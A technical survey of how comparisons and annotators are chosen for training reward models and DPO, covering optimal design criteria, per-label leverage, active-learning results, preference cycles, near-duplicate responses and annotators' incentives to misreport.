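### Equal leverage with one person in control

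In the D-optimal design for the example, all 100 labels have leverage 0.02. If the developer sends the 50 religious ones to a specialist in pastoral care, M and all the leverages stay the same, but the specialist has a directional share of 1.

Now suppose 50 annotators each answer one religious and one practical comparison. M is unchanged, but each annotator has a directional share of 0.02, the lowest possible. This is crossed assignment, in which every annotator gets the same mix of comparisons.

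A D-optimal design doesn't by itself prevent sole control, but it lets the developer prevent it through assignment. In the random draw with only one religious label, whoever answers that label has a directional share of 1, however the developer assigns the labels.

### Bradley–Terry designs depend on the rewards

The best design depends on the rewards that the labels are supposed to reveal, because M contains the factor p(1 − p) and p depends on those rewards. A larger difference in features makes a comparison more informative, as Liu and colleagues note, but it usually also makes the outcome more certain, which lowers p(1 − p).

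Suppose two responses differ on a single feature with weight θ, and the developer chooses the size of the difference, t. One label then provides t²p(1 − p) of information, where p is the probability that an annotator picks the better response. This is highest when the reward difference θt is about 2.4, which makes p about 92%. A developer who assumes θ = 1 would therefore choose t = 2.4. But if θ is actually 4, the reward difference is 9.6 and almost all annotators give the same answer. Each label then provides about a seventieth of the information it would have provided at t = 0.6, the best choice for θ = 4.

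A wrong guess about the rewards can also remove pairs from the design. Suppose a developer believes that responses A, B and C have rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The developer would expect to learn little from comparing A with C, since about 98% of annotators would pick A. The D-optimal design under that belief puts half of the labels on A–B, half on B–C and none on A–C. If the gaps between adjacent rewards were 0.7 instead of 2, the optimal design would include A–C. Han and colleagues cite Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008), who showed that the best set of pairs in a Bradley–Terry model can depend strongly on the unknown rewards.

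Scheid and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving p(1 − p) out of their design. They assume bounds on rewards that keep every reward difference below 2, so p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25, and ignoring it distorts the information by at most a factor of 2.4. A developer who expects larger differences can estimate p from a pilot round or, roughly, from the model being trained.

### Designs that aim at a good policy

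The classical criteria measure how well the developer knows the reward, but Han and colleagues measure how good the resulting policy is and derive a different criterion from that in three steps.

First, they show that near the optimum, the value a policy loses is roughly a quadratic function of the errors in its parameters, eᵀ I e, where e is the vector of errors and I is the policy's Fisher information matrix. In the linear case, I is the covariance of the features of the policy's own responses, averaged over prompts. An error in the parameter for a feature that hardly varies between those responses therefore lowers the policy's value only slightly.

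Second, the covariance of the errors after n labels is of order Σ⁻¹/n, where Σ is the average of z zᵀ over the design (up to a constant). Third, combining the two gives an expected loss of order trace(I Σ⁻¹)/n. They prove an upper bound of this form for DPO and a lower bound of the same form for any estimator, so the developer should choose the design that minimises trace(I Σ⁻¹).

The true I depends on the best policy, which is unknown. Han and colleagues compute it from the reference policy instead, reasoning that the KL penalty keeps the trained policy nearby. They prove that this substitution worsens the result by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far apart the two policies are.

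The effect on leverage depends on the prompts. For the earlier pool of 1,000 comparisons, suppose that responses vary in practical advice on every prompt but in religious consolation on only 1% of prompts. The entries of I might then be 1 for practical advice and 0.01 for religious consolation. The trace criterion gives 83 labels to practical advice and 17 to religious consolation. Each religious label therefore has a leverage of 0.059, about three times as much as in the D-optimal design and five times as much as a practical label.

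Flipping one answer moves the fitted reward difference by about four times that answer's leverage. For the religious pairs, this shift is 0.08 in the D-optimal design and 0.24 in the trace design. With β = 0.1, these shifts change the policy's odds between the two responses by factors of 2.2 and about 10. In the trace design, flipping an answer on practical advice changes the odds by a factor of only 1.6.

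The trace design still evens out how much average policy value is lost when one answer is flipped. When annotators are nearly evenly split, this loss is roughly proportional to zᵀM⁻¹ I M⁻¹z. The losses over all the labels add up to a multiple of trace(I M⁻¹), and an argument like that of Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the individual losses are equal at the optimum. So no design has a lower worst-case loss for the *average* user. In the example, a flipped religious answer changes the fitted weight ten times as much as a flipped practical answer, but the weight matters on a hundredth of the prompts. These effects cancel out because the loss grows with the square of the change in the weight.

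Whether that is acceptable depends on whom the developer wants to protect. In an average over all prompts, a large change for 1% of users counts the same as a small change for everyone. People who write to a model about a bereavement would have reason to object if a handful of annotators had determined how it answers them. A developer who shares that concern could give rare topics more weight in I, although this would lower average quality somewhat.

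In simulations with known rewards, Han and colleagues found that the design based on the reference policy did almost as well as one based on the true optimum, and better than uniform sampling. A rule that favoured the reference policy's most frequent responses did poorly. They then trained GPT-2-large on film reviews with 175 labels, choosing either 175 of 1,000 prompts or one of 28 pairs for each of 175 prompts. In both cases, the comparisons the design chose gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. They also trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on half or 60% of a pool of 160,800 pairs from the HH data. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the responses of the model trained on the pairs the design chose at all three sampling temperatures.

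In the language-model experiments, the alternative was to take the first comparisons in the pool, or the first two responses to each prompt. The results therefore support designing the selection, but they don't show that the trace criterion beats D-optimality. The experiments on choosing prompts and on the HH data also drew comparisons without replacement, while the theory allows repeats. This difference affects leverage. In the example with ten religious comparisons, a developer who can't repeat any of them gets at most ten religious labels, each with a leverage of at least 0.1, which is five times the D-optimal level.

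### Designs that aim at the right winner

Much of the research on choosing comparisons for language models relies on G-optimality or D-optimality. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) used D-optimal designs, with the number of labels per question fixed in advance, to learn how people rank items in a list. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these criteria lead to labeling the wrong comparisons. They want a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair, which depends only on the sign of each reward difference.

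Suppose the developer estimates one reward difference as 3, give or take 2, and another as 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first interval runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already clear, while the second includes zero. G-optimality still favours more labels on the first because its estimate is less certain. Zhao and Jun define the remaining uncertainty of a comparison as the half-width of its interval minus the size of the estimated difference. This is −1 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so their greedy algorithm selects the second for labelling. They also give a design version that minimises the largest value of √(zᵀM⁻¹z) / |z·θ|, which is the G-optimal objective with each standard error divided by the size of the true reward difference.

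They illustrate the gain with d separate directions, all with a reward difference of 1 except for one near-tie with a difference of ε. A greedy version of G-optimality spreads its labels almost evenly, so every direction gets as many as it takes to resolve the near-tie, and the total is of order d/ε². Their greedy algorithm stops collecting labels for a direction once the winner is clear, so its total is of order d + 1/ε². With 100 directions and ε = 0.1, G-optimality needs 10,000 labels and their algorithm needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

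The saving comes from concentrating leverage. If the 99 clear directions get 100 answers each, the design gives about 7,900 to the near-tie. Each direction has a total leverage of 1, so a single answer has a leverage of 0.01 in a clear direction and about 0.00013 in the near-tie. An answer in a clear direction is therefore about 79 times as influential as one in the near-tie.

Zhao and Jun's allocation almost doubles the highest leverage, which is a drawback for limiting individual influence, but it is arguably the better design if the verdicts are what count. If the same 17,800 answers are spread evenly, each direction gets 178. About 52.5% of honest answers in the near-tie favour the better response, so flipping four or five of the 178 would typically reverse that verdict, while reversing a clear direction would take about 41 flips. Under Zhao and Jun's allocation, it takes about 197 flips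 to reverse the near-tie and 23 to reverse a clear direction. The smallest number of dishonest answers that reverses at least one verdict therefore rises from about 5 to 23. Equal leverage is the right aim when a shift of a given size does the same harm everywhere, but not when some verdicts are close enough for a small shift to reverse them.

This calculation assumes the developer knows which pairs are near-ties. The algorithms must infer this from the answers, so an annotator's early answers can affect how many labels a pair gets. Zhao and Jun's guarantee for the design version requires data from comparisons chosen independently of earlier answers. The algorithm therefore collects a second set of answers to all the comparisons from its main rounds and fits the final model to those alone. Zhao and Jun prove that the leading term in the number of labels is within a constant factor of a lower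 bound for any method, and that the constant grows with the largest reward difference.

On the HH data, with a fixed language model supplying the features, the greedy algorithm picked the preferred response more accurately than five alternatives over 50 runs. D-optimality did well early, then improved more slowly. The trained reward models also chose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models judged the choices. The greedy algorithm beat all the alternatives, but its lead over D-optimality was small and some confidence intervals included zero.

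In a test on artificial data, Zhao and Jun built 100 comparisons with 15 features, in which the 40 near-ties all shared a single direction apart from their reward difference. Uncertainty sampling, which always selects the pair with the smallest estimated difference, used its labels on those 40. Many of the 60 clear comparisons kept wide intervals, and the method performed much worse than the others. It also leaves leverage dangerously concentrated, because the few answers that inform the neglected directions almost entirely determine the estimates there.

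### When annotators disagree, the design changes the answer

The analysis so far assumes that there is one true reward and that a better design gives a more accurate estimate of it. If annotators want different things, the choice of comparisons also affects what the fitted reward converges to, and collecting more labels does not remove this effect.

Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and always answer according to their rankings. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A 2-to-1 split gives a fitted reward difference of ln 2, or 0.69.

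| Pairs asked | Fitted reward of A | Fitted reward of B | Fitted reward of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | A |
| B–C and C–A | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | B |
| C–A and A–B | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | C |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |

Choosing which pair to leave out determines the winner. If the developer asks only about A–B and B–C, the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, although two thirds prefer C to A. A policy that starts from even odds and is trained with β = 0.1 would then favour A over C by about a million to one.

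Leverage doesn't reveal this, because every annotator answers the same questions and so has a total share and a directional share of exactly one third in every row of the table. The measures limit any one annotator's influence on the fit, but not that of the person who picks the questions.

Whether a D-optimal design helps or hurts here depends on the developer's initial guess. If they start by assuming equal rewards, the design includes all three pairs equally often and produces the tie. If they start by believing that A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, it leaves out A–C, as in the earlier example. The answers then rank A first, B second and C third, which seems to confirm the guess. If the developer had started with the order B, C, A, the answers would have seemed to confirm that instead. In this case, the developer can fix the problem by designing a second round around the fitted gaps,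 which are 0.69 instead of 2. That round would include A–C and expose the cycle.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when such disagreements arise from something the model can't see, such as who is answering, standard preference learning fits a reward that ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, averaged over all of them. Annotators can therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

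Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, make the connection exact. For a model with a separate reward for each response and a penalty λ on large rewards, they show that the fitted rewards r satisfy, for every response x,

actual average win rate of x = λ · r(x) + average win rate of x that the fitted rewards predict

This holds when every pair has equal weight in the fit. If the developer asks about some pairs more often, the averages are weighted by the number of labels on each pair. In the first row of the table, C's defeat of A has zero weight, so A's win rate comes entirely from its comparison with B.

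A perfect design wouldn't solve the whole problem either. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited labels, no method can reliably recover the average of the annotators' rewards. If both annotators give B a reward 0.69 higher than A, each picks A a third of the time. If one instead puts B ahead by 4.6 and the other puts A ahead by 0.65, the first almost never picks A and the second picks it about 66% of the time, so A still wins a third of the comparisons overall. B's average lead is 0.69 in the first case and nearly 2 in the second, but the data look the same if the labels don't record who answered.

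The developer therefore has to decide what to estimate before choosing a design. Liu and colleagues list four possible targets: an average reward, separate rewards for subgroups, a personal reward for each user, and some robust combination. They treat the choice among them as an open statistical question. The developer can't use an optimality criterion to make that choice, because each target has its own M.

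### Near-duplicate responses

A well-known weakness of Borda count is that adding a copy of one option can change which of the others wins. Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which 40% of annotators rank three responses a, b, c, another 30% rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30% rank them b, c, a. In each group, a response's Bradley–Terry strength is ten times that of the next one down, a reward gap of 2.3. Adding up each response's win rates (with 0.50 against itself) gives 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c, so a wins. If the developer adds an exact copy of c to the pool and compares all pairs equally often, the totals become 2.04 for a, 2.14 for b and 1.91 for each copy of c, so b wins even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

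Doubling the weight of comparisons with c helps b because b beats c 64% of the time, while a beats c only 45% of the time. Near-copies can have the same effect, and when models write the responses, a pool can easily contain many with nearly the same content.

As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other in the dataset, so a near-copy mostly splits the original's weight. In their illustration, three points in a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth point close to the third gives those two a combined weight of 0.42, while the others fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. They prove that if every pair has enough labels, adding a close enough copy changes the fitted rewards by an arbitrarily small amount under this weighting, which the ordinary fit does not guarantee.

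Procaccia and colleagues also tested the weighted method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward with the original dataset, but favored descriptions of art when near-copies were added. The weighted method gave nearly the same rewards with both datasets. The test used a single prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say they don't know how common the problem is in real data.

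D-optimality itself gives some protection against near-copies in the pool when the reward depends on shared features. Near-copies have almost the same features, so comparisons that involve them have almost the same z, and adding them barely changes the D-optimal M. A random draw, by contrast, gives more labels to the kinds of response the models produced most often. The protection disappears if each response has its own reward, because every copy then adds a parameter, and a D-optimal design has to assign labels to it as it would to any new response.

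## How do active-learning methods pick comparisons and annotators, and how many labels do they save?

Active-learning methods score each candidate comparison by how useful its answer should be, ask annotators about the highest-scoring ones, and refit the model before scoring again. In published tests, the savings range from about half the labels to none. Any saving also concentrates influence in the labels that remain. If the comparisons still determine the same parameters, halving the number of labels doubles their average leverage. Some methods also choose the annotator, which can concentrate influence much further.

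### Fit, score, ask, refit

A developer starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled pairs. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, ran the loop like this:

1. Fit a reward model to all the labels collected so far.
2. Draw 500 prompts with ten responses each. Every prompt offers 45 pairs, so there are 22,500 possible comparisons.
3. Score a pool of these candidates with the fitted model and send the best ones for labelling, between 125 and 1,000 per round.
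4. Add the answers to the labelled set and retrain the whole model.

Their best-performing scores did better with small rounds than with large ones. Retraining took only a few minutes because their reward model was a small network on top of fixed language-model features. In online training, the current policy writes new responses for every round, so the pool changes with the policy.

### What the scores measure

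The simplest score is predictive uncertainty. The model predicts the probability p that an annotator picks response A over response B, and the developer selects the comparisons with the highest entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/2. But the model can predict 50% either because its training data included hundreds of similar pairs that were near-ties, or because it had no relevant training data.

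Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) separates those two cases by measuring how much models disagree. The developer draws several models that all fit the labels reasonably well, then calculates a score by subtracting the average entropy of their individual predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. If two models both predict 50%, the score is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.325, so the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368.

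The third main score is the greedy version of D-optimality. Let H be the information matrix of the labels so far, plus any penalty term. Adding a comparison with feature difference z and weight w = p(1 − p) raises the log-determinant of H by

log(1 + w · zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

In 2024, Muldrew and colleagues proposed a rule that relies partly on a fourth score, the size of the estimated reward gap between the two responses. The pairs that score highest on this measure are those that score lowest on entropy.

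These scores can lead to very different choices. Take the earlier example with 90 labels on practical advice and 10 on religious consolation, and suppose the fitted weights are 0 and 1, respectively. The diagonal entries of H are then 22.5 for practical advice and about 2.0 for religious consolation.

| Candidate comparison | Chance of the likelier answer | Entropy | Reward gap | D-optimal gain |
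|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice, differing by 1 unit | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Religious consolation, differing by 2 units | 88% | 0.37 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Religious consolation, differing by 6 units | 99.8% | 0.02 | 6 | 0.04 |

Each score picks a different candidate. Entropy picks a question about practical advice, where the model already has plenty of data. The reward gap picks a question whose answer is almost certain. The D-optimal gain accounts for both the existing data and the certainty of the answer.

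### The greedy D-optimal rule picks the highest leverage

Write g for w · zᵀH⁻¹z, which is the comparison's leverage measured against the labels collected so far. It can exceed 1, because H does not yet include the comparison itself. Once the answer is in, H becomes H + w z zᵀ, and the Sherman–Morrison formula for updating an inverse gives the new leverage:

h = g / (1 + g)

So 1 − h = 1/(1 + g), and the D-optimal gain log(1 + g) equals −log(1 − h). The greedy rule therefore always selects the comparison whose answer will have the highest leverage when it arrives. In the table, the answer on religious consolation with a two-unit difference would have a leverage of 0.18, and the one on practical advice would have a leverage of 0.01.

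Later answers to the same comparison reduce that leverage, and in the final fit all the answers have equal leverage, regardless of their order. With a penalty of 0.1, the single answer that joined the two groups in the earlier example had a leverage of 0.71. With two answers, each would have 0.25/0.60 = 0.42. With ten, each would have about 0.10, and with fifty, about 0.02.

The amount of dilution depends on the labeling budget. If all directions start equally uncertain, the greedy rule covers each one once before repeating any, so with d features the first d labels all have high leverage when they arrive. A developer who uses 3,072 features and stops at 5,000 labels can have an average leverage as high as 0.61, compared with 0.024 in the earlier calculation for the full HH data.

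The link to leverage is even more direct when choosing a whole round at once. Testing every possible set of 500 pairs would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues treat the entire pool as labeled and compute how quickly the determinant would change with each pair's weight. They then take the pairs with the highest rates. Because this rate is proportional to a pair's leverage in the pool, these are also the pairs with the highest leverage, which are the ones least like the rest of the pool.

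### Savings from better questions

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, report one of the largest savings in labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. Their method, ADPO, uses the recorded label only when the model's estimated reward gap is below a threshold. For other pairs, it uses the model's own prediction as the label (a pseudo-label).

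| Training method | Labels used | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO on all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Active selection without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| Active selection with pseudo-labels (ADPO) | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO did slightly better than full DPO with 52% of the labels. But ordinary DPO lost only 0.06 points when it stopped at 35,700 labels, and active selection without pseudo-labels did no better than that. So most of the saving was possible without choosing questions, and the extra gain came from the pseudo-labels. That gain was mainly on TruthfulQA, where ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than full DPO, while it averaged 0.3 points lower across the other five benchmarks. The benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, so they give only indirect evidence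 of how well the model learned people's preferences.

Pseudo-labels also make influence harder to measure. About 30,000 of the labels in ADPO's training data are the model's own predictions, which depend on the answers people had given by then. An early answer can therefore affect the policy through many pairs that its annotator never saw. A leverage calculation that treated pseudo-labels as independent answers would understate the human annotators' influence.

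Ji and colleagues also prove that a related algorithm needs on the order of d²/Δ² questions, however many prompts it processes, where Δ is the smallest reward gap between a best response and any worse one. The proof assumes a linear reward and a known Δ, and does not cover ADPO.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules at equal numbers of labels. They used three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the helpful and harmless parts of the HH data, and a separate reward model in place of human annotators. Two versions of D-optimality, one of which also counts the labels from earlier rounds, gave the most accurate rankings of responses and the best top pick from 500 responses. The results of these two versions also varied less between runs than the other rules' results.

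All eight rules became more efficient when the researchers allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. In the circuit picture, these comparisons are wires between prompts that otherwise have no direct connection. They should also lower the leverage of single labels, although annotators may struggle to judge whether a good answer about tax is better than a good answer about grief.

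### Savings that depend on the model

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, adapted the leverage score to DPO, where the language model itself supplies the reward. They replaced z with the difference between the reward gradients of the two responses. Each gradient describes how the reward would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. They compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers, scaled it to unit length and selected the pairs with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z, where V is the sum of z zᵀ over the pairs already chosen. This is the greedy D-optimal rule, except that it omits the factor p(1 − p) and rescales the gradients.

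In each round, Lin and colleagues chose 50 pairs from 3,000 and had a reward model label them. The tests covered summaries of Reddit posts and long answers from the WebGPT data, with models of 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters. ActiveDPO's responses earned higher average rewards than those from random selection and two earlier active methods, though the gap had closed by the last round in one test. Lin and colleagues expect selection rules to perform more alike on noisy data and on larger models. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the responses, so the results don't show whether people would have noticed the improvement.

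At 50 labels a round, the labels would not outnumber the 8,192 features until round 164. Before then, in the linear approximation, any comparison that isn't a combination of the others has leverage 1 unless a penalty reduces it. Short training has a similar effect because it limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Still, when a method is designed to need very few labels, there are few other labels to correct a bad one.

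Lin and colleagues also found that the best data depend on the model. They fine-tuned two versions of Gemma-2B on different text, then trained both on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one version its best win rate gave the other its worst. Leverage also depends on the model's features, so a developer who switches models should recalculate each annotator's share.

### When random selection did as well

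*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compares random selection with an active rule in online DPO. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 training pairs in each setting, with reward models or GPT-5 models as annotators. The active rule first selects the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest estimated reward gap.

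The active rule gave no consistent advantage over random selection. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random selection produced higher win rates over the starting model than the active rule on all three models tested (86% vs. 79%, 85% vs. 66%, and 69% vs. 65%). When a strong open reward model was the judge, the two methods differed by about one percentage point or less on two of the models, and random selection led by four points on the third. The active rule also took 20 times as long per round (181 seconds vs. 9).

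The active rule did help where training was fragile. With weaker reward models as judges, some random-selection runs collapsed and the models lost much of their general ability. In one such setting, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points on average with random selection but hardly changed with the active rule.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a random sample is hard to improve on because responses from the current policy are already so informative. Their selection rule probably matters too. It is a version of the rule that Muldrew and colleagues proposed, which Lin and colleagues found did worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues explain that choosing pairs with a large estimated reward gap is useful in early rounds, when the model is often confidently wrong. Later, it mostly picks pairs whose winner is already clear, and those have a low p(1 − p).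 Shen and colleagues also found that D-optimality did better than selection by reward gap. The negative result from Oh and colleagues is therefore strong evidence against selecting by reward gap, but weaker evidence against selecting by leverage.

Average win rates are also a poor measure of performance on rare topics, where one annotator can end up providing all the labels if comparisons are drawn at random. So a developer who wants to limit any one annotator's influence may have reason to choose comparisons carefully even when doing so doesn't save labels.

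### Choosing the annotator as well

In the methods described so far, the developer chooses only the comparisons. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) proposes a method that chooses the comparison and the annotator together.

They assume that all annotators share the same true reward but differ in consistency, s, which they call rationality:

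P(annotator picks A) = σ(s · (r(A) − r(B)))

An annotator with s = 0 chooses between the two responses at random, and one with s = 1 follows the standard Bradley–Terry model. Doubling s has the same effect on the answers as doubling the reward gap. Each annotator has a separate s for every category of question, so a lawyer can be consistent on law and less consistent on music.

With a linear reward, this is logistic regression on s · z instead of z. One answer therefore adds

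s² · p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

to the information matrix. The trade-off is the same as for larger feature differences: doubling s quadruples the first factor but lowers p(1 − p). Leaving out z zᵀ, the table shows how much information one answer supplies.

| True reward gap | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

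The optimum of about 2.4 now applies to s times the reward gap, so the most informative annotator is roughly the one for whom this product is closest to 2.4 on a ratio scale. When the gap is small, that is usually the most consistent annotator. When the gap is 3, an annotator with s = 1 supplies more than four times as much information as one with s = 2.

The paper's first theorem is that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative, because mistakes reveal the size of the gap between two responses' rewards. If A's reward is 3 higher, an annotator with s = 2 picks A 99.8% of the time, and that rate would barely change if the gap were 4. An annotator with s = 0.5 picks A 82% of the time, and that rate would change noticeably. If the developer only wants to know which response is better, the most consistent annotator is still the best choice.

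Liu and colleagues read the theorem as support for recruiting annotators from different disciplines, for instance by not relying only on lawyers for legal questions. But their model assumes that everyone has the same true reward, so non-lawyers help only by making mistakes at an informative rate. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adding different perspectives helps.

Liu and colleagues note that the theorem agrees with earlier experiments in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman, Svegliato and Russell, 2023). *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman and co-authors, 2026) develops the idea further. Both papers choose only which annotator to ask, and they assume each annotator is equally consistent on every kind of question.

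### The algorithm and its results

Liu and colleagues' algorithm starts with a varied set of comparisons and several annotators. At each step, it uses the current estimate of θ to compute s² · p(1 − p) · zᵀH⁻¹z for every pairing of a comparison with an annotator. The developer asks the annotator in the highest-scoring pairing to label its comparison, then refits θ. To save time, the developer can select the top 50 or 100 pairings at once.

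The final policy is deliberately conservative, maximising the lowest reward that any plausible θ would give rather than the estimated reward. Liu and colleagues prove that the design approaches the D-optimal design as labels accumulate, and that the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

The first test of the method was a simulation with 20 annotators, five categories of question and 1,000 labels. The average error in θ was 1.25 when the algorithm chose both comparisons and annotators, 1.48 when it chose only comparisons, 2.16 when it chose only annotators, and 3.30 when both were picked at random. If error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, random selection would need about seven times as many labels to match the full method.

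The gains were much smaller on real data. Liu and colleagues built 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, treating the response with the higher human score as the winner. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 categories, used Gemma-7b-it to turn each response into 3,072 features, and allowed 5,000 labels. The fitted reward model then chose the best of two to four responses per question. The table gives the average human score, out of 100, of the responses it chose.

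| What the algorithm chose | Rounds of 50 | Rounds of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotators only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Comparisons only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Neither (random selection) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

The full method beat random selection by 1.0 point in rounds of 50 and by 0.5 points in rounds of 100, both statistically significant differences. Random selection came second in rounds of 100 and beat choosing only the comparisons at both round sizes. This reverses the simulation result, in which choosing comparisons helped more than choosing annotators.

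PRISM is also not well suited to testing annotator selection. Each prompt has only one annotator, so we can't tell from the data how a different group would have judged the same responses.

### What annotator selection does to shares

The value of a combination has two parts. The first, zᵀH⁻¹z, depends on the comparison and falls each time someone answers a similar one, so the algorithm soon moves on to other comparisons. The second, s² · p(1 − p), depends on the annotator and the reward gap. It doesn't fall as that annotator answers more questions, so it doesn't move the algorithm on to other people.

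Suppose ten annotators have consistencies of 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0, and every comparison is a near-tie. If the developer asks one question at a time, the tenth annotator gets every question. That annotator's total share and directional share are both 1, even though the ninth annotator is only slightly less consistent, at 1.8.

Random assignment would not give annotators equal leverage either, if the fit takes consistency into account. Each annotator would answer 10% of the questions, but the tenth would have 26% of the total leverage because information grows with s². Flipping one of the tenth annotator's answers would also move the fitted reward ten times as far as flipping one of the first annotator's, because the shift is proportional to s.

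In practice, three things spread the questions across annotators. Less consistent annotators get the comparisons with large reward gaps. Selecting 50 or 100 combinations at once can send the same comparison to several people. Consistency also varies by category, so the most consistent annotator can differ between categories. This variation may even out the total shares without lowering the directional shares. For example, if religious consolation has features of its own and one person is the most consistent on that topic, the algorithm may send them nearly every near-tie about it.

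Liu and colleagues report accuracy and response quality, but not how many of the 5,000 labels each group supplied or how much influence it had. Their algorithm also chose among 14 groups rather than PRISM's 1,500 participants, so someone would still have to decide whom to ask within a group. The experiments by Shen, Lin, Oh and their colleagues could not have measured annotators' influence, because a model supplied the labels in each run. A developer who uses annotator selection has the data to measure it, since the algorithm has to record whom it chose for each question.

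### Strong preferences can look like consistency

The theory assumes the developer knows how consistent each annotator is. In practice, the developer has to estimate this from past answers. The model makes it hard to tell a reliable annotator from a biased one, because the probability of an answer depends only on the product of the annotator's consistency, s, and the reward gap. Someone who cares three times as much as others about a feature therefore gives the same answers as someone who has ordinary preferences but is three times as consistent.

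Suppose the fitted reward puts A ahead of B by 1, and typical annotators pick A 73% of the time. One annotator strongly favours responses like A and picks it 95% of the time, so the best fit sets that person's consistency at about 3. On near-ties, the algorithm would score their answers as nine times as valuable as a typical annotator's and send them the questions.

A dissenter who picks B 73% of the time would need a consistency of −1 to fit the model, but the model doesn't allow negative values. If they disagree in this way throughout a category, their estimated consistency there is zero, so the algorithm assigns no value to their answers and stops selecting them. The labels collected after that show more agreement than the original group had.

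The process can also reinforce itself if the developer keeps updating the estimates. An annotator who answers most of the questions on a topic largely determines the fitted reward on that topic, so their later answers will tend to agree with it, making the annotator look even more consistent.

These risks are inferences from the model, not experimental findings, but the way Liu and colleagues estimated consistency in additional tests makes them more plausible. Those tests used three language models as annotators on the HH and UltraFeedback datasets. Liu and colleagues fitted a reward to the existing labels, then estimated each annotator's consistency from how well its answers matched that reward. The estimate therefore measured agreement with whoever had supplied the earlier labels.

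Liu and colleagues simulated errors in the estimates of annotators' consistency by adding random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 to the true values, which ranged from 0 to 2. The resulting policies remained about as good, but the errors were unrelated to the annotators' preferences. A test of the risk described here would include an annotator who reliably favours one kind of response, estimate everyone's consistency from their answers, and track that annotator's share of the questions over the rounds.

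## What can an annotator gain by misreporting when the questions are fixed?

Annotators who don't choose the questions can still gain by answering dishonestly. If the developer averages everyone's rewards, the lie that helps an annotator is usually an exaggeration. In the worst case, a liar who gains almost nothing can deprive the other annotators of nearly all the reward they would have had. Some training rules remove most of the incentive to lie, but these rules mostly leave out how strongly people feel. The rule with the most detailed guarantee also requires every annotator to answer a broad set of questions.

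### A lie that pays

In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, annotators lie by answering their n fixed comparisons as if they had different weights. They can't go back and flip single answers, because an honest annotator might do the same to correct a slip. The developer wants the policy with the highest welfare, which is the average reward across annotators. The model has no KL penalty, so the policy always gives the highest-scoring response.

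Kleine Buening and colleagues first test a rule that fits a separate reward to each annotator and maximises the average. Their example has two annotators, two responses and enough labels to make the fits exact. The responses have two features, which we can call religious consolation and practical advice. Response A has half a unit of each, and response B has three quarters of a unit of consolation and no advice.

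| | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2, true weights (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Annotator 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average after the lie | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Annotator 1 doesn't care about practical advice but pretends to dislike it, and the policy switches from A to B. This raises annotator 1's true reward from 0.50 to 0.75 and cuts annotator 2's from 0.50 to 0. The lie is hard to spot because, in a direct comparison, an honest annotator 1 would pick B 56% of the time, and the false weights raise that to 68%.

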